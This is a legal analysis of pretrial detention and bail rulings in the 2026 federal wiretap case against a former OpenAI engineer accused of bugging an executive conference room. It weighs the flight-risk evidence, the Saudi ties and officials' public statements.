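Under section 3142(f), a judge may reopen a detention hearing before trial if the side asking has information that it did not know at the first hearing and that bears on whether release conditions would work. A better argument from the same facts is not enough. In United States v. Hare (1989), another federal appeals court upheld a refusal to reopen a hearing for testimony from a defendant's relatives and a friend, because he could have called them at the original hearing.

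### What prosecutors and the defence filed

The table lists the main claims in the detention memo alongside the defence's responses in its October filings, mostly as Ortutay and Marcelo reported them.

| Prosecutors' claim | Defence's answer |
|---|---|
| Alfozan was "mere days" from leaving on a one-way ticket for October 12 | He bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for about two months of parental leave |
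| A note entitled "Riyadh tasks" listed steps for settling there | No specific answer reported, but his lawyers wrote that he always planned to return to the Bay Area |
| A Saudi royal was recruiting him for an AI initiative | No specific answer reported |
| A Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave the day after the arrest | No specific answer reported about the payment |
| He had savings from a decade in the technology industry and at least two Saudi bank accounts | He would accept confinement at home, GPS monitoring and travel restrictions |
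| Saudi Arabia has no extradition treaty with the United States | He would surrender his passport |
| He had "little incentive" to stay for the case | He had lived in the US for 15 years, had been a permanent resident since 2020 and had a citizenship interview in November |

The defence directly answered the claims about the tickets and Alfozan's life in California. The press reports include no specific defence response about his Saudi contacts. Prosecutors had an advantage there because they chose which messages to quote. The defence may also have preferred not to explain private messages in a public filing while prosecutors were considering more charges.

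### The messages with the royal

Prosecutors say Alfozan was in "frequent communication" over WhatsApp throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, whom they have not publicly named. The royal allegedly told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and wanted him to join it. In May 2026 the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!", and Alfozan replied "100", according to ABC News. Prosecutors interpret the reply as agreement.

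That reading is probably right, because "100" is common shorthand for complete agreement. But Alfozan could agree with a patriotic compliment from a royal without accepting a job, and he was still working at OpenAI five months later.

When the royal asked when he would leave OpenAI, Alfozan allegedly answered that he would not go until his stock had vested. Technology companies often pay employees partly in shares that vest, or become fully theirs, only after a certain period of work. His answer supports the prosecution's case because it implies that he planned to leave eventually. It could also support the defence, because an employee with unvested stock has a reason to come back from parental leave. A large block vesting shortly before October 12 would suggest that he was ready to go, and one due in 2027 would suggest that he meant to return, but the press accounts give no vesting dates.

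Ortutay and Marcelo report that he was also exploring other career opportunities in Saudi Arabia. This is unremarkable in itself, since Saudi Arabia has invested heavily in AI and a Saudi engineer at a leading American company is an obvious person to recruit.

The messages quoted in press reports contain no request for information about OpenAI and no mention of a recorder, which is important for the wiretap case. Prosecutors had every reason to quote such a message in October if they had one, although they may have found more messages since.

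The memo dates the latest contact to October 5, the day a camera allegedly filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. The date proves little without the text of the message, because people who write to each other often will sometimes do so on important dates. A message telling the royal that he had failed to find something would be very damaging.

Prosecutors referred to other contacts with the Saudi government in their November motion. Focal News reports that Alfozan used WhatsApp to communicate with representatives of the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology. The ministry deals with technology policy, so its staff could have had ordinary professional reasons to talk to a Saudi engineer in San Francisco. The Saudi government did not immediately respond to requests for comment when the memo became public, according to One News Page's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of device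 plot linked to Saudi royal* (2026).

CNBC reported that Alfozan was a venture partner at a Saudi investment firm alongside a named prince. Prosecutors have not publicly linked that prince to the WhatsApp messages, and the Saudi royal family has thousands of members, so someone else may have sent them.

### The note and the tickets

Investigators found a note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on September 13. According to ABC News, it listed finding an apartment, finding a job for Alfozan's wife and getting a Saudi passport for his son.

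Two of these tasks would fit a two-month visit, since the family would need somewhere to live and a Saudi father may want a passport for his child wherever they settle. Finding a job is harder to explain, because few people look for work in a city they plan to leave in eight weeks. The note therefore suggests that the couple were at least considering a longer stay, though it could also have been a list for a later move, after his stock had vested.

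Parents with a new baby may buy one-way tickets because they don't know when they want to come home, but people who are emigrating buy them too. Alfozan's request for parental leave could help show whether he planned to return, since companies normally ask for a return date. So could any arrangements for his house in California, such as a lease to a tenant.

The defence's best point about the tickets is when Alfozan bought them. If he bought them more than two weeks before September 28, he had them by about September 13, the day he last edited the note, so he cannot have booked them in a panic after OpenAI found the recorder. But he could still have planned to record meetings and then leave. Prosecutors say he was asking about executives and meeting rooms from mid-August, and that the recordings on his computer run throughout September.

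Alfozan's citizenship interview was due in November, when the family would have been in Saudi Arabia if they had left on October 12 and stayed for two months. The reported filings do not address this conflict. He may have planned to fly back for the interview or ask for another date, or the government may have scheduled it after he bought the tickets. Any of these would adequately explain the conflict, and letters from the immigration service should show when he learned of the appointment. Without such an explanation, the interview is weaker evidence that he intended to stay in the United States than it first appears.

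His conduct before the arrest is more helpful to him. At some point OpenAI put him on leave and took back his work equipment, so he must have realised that something was wrong. He had a passport, money and a ticket, but he did not leave the country. If his leave began several days before October 9, his staying would be some of the best evidence that he does not flee when under suspicion. If it began only a few hours before the FBI arrested him, he had little chance to go.

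### The family's departure

Alfozan's wife and infant son left the United States on October 10. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for their one-way business-class tickets, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). His wife had originally been due to fly on October 12.

Press accounts differ on who bought which ticket. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays WIRED, reports an allegation that the Saudi government bought a ticket for a few days after the arrest, and adds that the wife left sooner. Ortutay and Marcelo, as well as ABC News, report that Alfozan booked the October 12 flight himself and Saudi officials paid for the earlier one. The difference matters because if the Saudi government had paid for the original tickets in September, its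 involvement would have begun before the alleged installation, not in response to the arrest.

Governments often help citizens in trouble abroad, and a mother alone with a baby after her husband's arrest would be an obvious case. The official's job makes his involvement more unusual, since consular staff would normally handle this. It is not clear whether the official acted on orders or as a friend or relative of the family.

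Whatever the reason, the departure of Alfozan's wife and child made it harder for him to get bail. Having them at home in California would have been one of his strongest reasons to stay, but after October 10 he would have had to leave the country to join them. The flight also suggested that Saudi officials could get people out of the country within a day.

### The October 19 ruling

Tse heard the request for detention on October 19. Alfozan wore orange prison clothing and did not speak during the hour-long hearing, Al-Monitor reported. Tse found a "significant" risk that he would fail to appear and ordered him held.

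EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026) reports that the defence proposed that Alfozan pledge $1 million in assets as security and that the Saudi consulate back a bond. The consulate was willing to work with a bail bonds firm, which guarantees a defendant's bail for a fee.

The consulate's offer hurt Alfozan's case for release. According to KQED, Tse cited the Saudi government's readiness to pay an indeterminate and "possibly limitless" amount. Focal News reports that Tse also cited the government's purchase of the one-way tickets for Alfozan's wife and son.

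Tse's objection follows from how a bond works. A defendant who flees forfeits the money, so the bond gives him a reason to come back only if the loss would hurt him or people he cares about. If a foreign government covers the whole sum and does not mind losing it, he can flee without losing any money himself. Section 3142(g) lets a judge ask where the security comes from and requires the judge to refuse property that, because of its source, will not reasonably assure the defendant's return. Lawyers call this inquiry a Nebbia hearing, after a 1966 case.

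The concern also had a well-known precedent. In 2017 a Saudi student cut off his ankle monitor and disappeared while awaiting trial in Portland, Oregon, over the hit-and-run death of a 15-year-old girl. The Saudi consulate had put up $100,000 for his bail, and he was soon back in Saudi Arabia. In an intelligence bulletin it released in January 2020, the FBI judged that Saudi officials "almost certainly" helped Saudi citizens escape legal trouble in the United States. The Saudi government has denied helping the student.

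This history makes Tse's caution reasonable, but officials' help for other Saudis shows only that similar help might be available to Alfozan. Under Motamedi, prosecutors still had to show that he was likely to accept it.

### The November 24 release

Rizk's mid-November motion for release relied heavily on the alleged admission that prosecutors had no new evidence that Alfozan had stolen anything or acted as a foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that he remained a flight risk because of his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", and that the motion "blithely dismisses the seriousness" of the existing charge, Bot Mutiny reported.

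Tse ruled for Alfozan on November 24. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to a New York Times report relayed by Deccan Chronicle. He added that a case limited to intercepting conversations did not justify keeping Alfozan in jail.

Tse was describing the case that prosecutors had brought so far, and "right now" left room for a different one. The Jerusalem Post's summary goes further, presenting his decision as a finding about the evidence of spying. Tse did not rule that Alfozan had no improper dealings with Saudi Arabia, and a bail hearing on a wiretap charge would have been the wrong place to decide that.

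Alfozan had to wear the ankle monitor and stay in northern California, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), which relays CNBC. He was to wait for the trial at his home south of San Francisco. It is unclear whether he was confined to the house, but the ban on leaving the region suggests that he could go out, at least with permission, because the ban would otherwise be unnecessary.

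An ankle monitor can track a defendant and sound an alarm if he cuts it off, but it cannot stop him from boarding a plane. Surrendering a passport is usually a stronger barrier, but less so if the defendant's government might issue him new travel documents. Much of the pressure on Alfozan to stay therefore comes from the bond.

### What changed between the rulings

As far as press reports show, the family was still abroad in late November. There was still no extradition treaty, but several other circumstances had changed.

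| | October 19 | November 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial security | Offered: $1 million in his own assets, with backing from the Saudi consulate | Ordered: a $1 million bond, with $500,000 from him and the rest guaranteed by three friends |
| Supervision | Offered: confinement at home, GPS monitoring, travel limits and surrender of his passport | Ordered: an ankle monitor and no travel outside northern California |
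| State of the investigation | Prosecutors warned of "additional serious charges" | Still one count, with no new evidence of theft or foreign agency, according to the defence |
| Evidence of recording | A memory card that investigators could not read | Dozens of alleged recordings on his computer |
| Trial date | None | January 20, 2027 |

The main change was the source of the money rather than the size of the bond, since $1 million was already on offer in October. If Alfozan disappears, three long-standing friends will owe up to $500,000 between them, and many people who would give up their own savings would hesitate to ruin their friends. This answers much of Tse's objection, but the Saudi government could in theory repay the friends afterwards.

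The Hare decision shows that friends coming forward would, on its own, have been a doubtful reason to reopen the hearing unless Alfozan could explain why they had not done so in October. The state of the investigation was a better reason, because nobody could have known on October 19 what another month of work would turn up. It is unclear from the reports which new information Tse relied on, but his remark about the missing "spy story" suggests it was the state of the investigation.

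The lack of new charges also mattered to the flight risk, because a defendant has more reason to run from a long sentence than from a short one. The wiretap count carries at most five years, against 15 for economic espionage. Failing to appear in court is a federal crime that could add as many as five years, and Alfozan would also lose $500,000 and any realistic chance of living in the United States again. If he faces only the wiretap count, fleeing could leave him worse off than a conviction would, but he would have more reason to flee if he expected an espionage charge.

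The audio files weighed in favor of detention, because stronger evidence makes a conviction more likely and gives a defendant more reason to flee. Tse still released Alfozan, which is consistent with Motamedi, where the strength of the evidence gets the least weight, and with a trial only eight weeks away.

The October ruling was cautious but defensible, given an offer of foreign money and an investigation that was ten days old. The case for release was stronger by November, because prosecutors had had time to support their suspicions about Saudi Arabia and had not yet done so on the public record.

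### The motion to revoke the release

Prosecutors wrote in their November 25 motion that Alfozan was "disincentivized to stay in the United States to see this case through", according to KQED.

Federal law has two procedures that lawyers describe as revoking release. Section 3148 lets a judge jail a defendant who breaks the conditions of release. Section 3145 lets prosecutors ask the district judge to overturn a magistrate judge's release order, even if the defendant has obeyed every condition. The quoted passages contain no allegation that Alfozan broke a condition, and they refer to what "the magistrate court" decided, so prosecutors were almost certainly using section 3145.

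That limits the value of the defence's reply that he was complying with all his conditions. A week of compliance is mildly reassuring, but it does not answer the claim that the conditions are too weak. Under United States v. Koenig (1990), a Ninth Circuit decision, the district judge considers the evidence afresh, without deferring to the magistrate judge's conclusion. Prosecutors therefore had to persuade a second judge that Alfozan would probably flee, but did not have to show that Tse had made a mistake. KQED and Focal News published their reports on December 3, before the hearing produced a result.

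### The officials' national-security statements

Three senior officials commented on the arrest in the US Department of Justice's October 13 press release, before the detention memo existed. Their statements, which do not closely match the filings, have shaped the public impression that this is a spying case.

| Official | Statement | What the filings are reported to allege |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | The case shows why winning the "global super intelligence race" is a national security matter; the intelligence community protects American intellectual property from "foreign threats" | Alfozan is a Saudi citizen with Saudi contacts; no reported allegation that Saudi Arabia directed the recording |
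| Kash Patel, FBI director | Alfozan allegedly hid the recorder to capture talk about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology"; protecting such work is a top counterintelligence priority | Meetings in the room covered research, but also product plans, business deals and relations with government |
| Craig Missakian, US attorney | The arrest shows efforts to prosecute people who "seek to steal our technology, as alleged in the complaint" | One count of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations; no theft charge |

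Clayton's statement is the furthest from the charge. A reader would naturally take "foreign threats" to mean that a foreign government was involved in this case, though he did not say so. He also had an institutional interest in the subject, because he leads the "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force that he praised President Trump for creating, as the Washington Examiner reported in October 2026.

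Patel stayed closer to the complaint by using "allegedly" and describing the recorder, but his reference to counterintelligence (work against foreign spies) went beyond it. Missakian's words are the most open to criticism because his office wrote the charge. By adding "as alleged in the complaint," he made it sound as though the complaint charges theft. It does not, although a person who records a confidential meeting may well be trying to take information from it.

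Prosecutors were more careful about motive in the detention memo. They wrote that Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he wanted "to enrich himself by enhancing his own business prospects" or to help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor. Prosecutors had not settled on a motive five days after the officials spoke, and the wiretap law did not require them to. The recruitment messages fit personal gain at least as well as helping a foreign government, because an engineer hoping for a senior job in a new Saudi venture might want inside knowledge of OpenAI even if nobody had asked for it.

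The statements sound more alarming than they are because they use "super intelligence", the administration's name for all AI. An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to adopt the term without changing the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). When Patel spoke of OpenAI's "super intelligence technology" two weeks later, he could have meant ChatGPT or any other OpenAI product.

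The statements are not evidence at trial either, but potential jurors may have read them. Under Justice Department regulations, officials should limit their comments on pending cases to facts that are beyond dispute, partly to protect the right to a fair trial. Chhabria can ask about the publicity during jury selection and dismiss anyone who has already decided that Alfozan is a spy.
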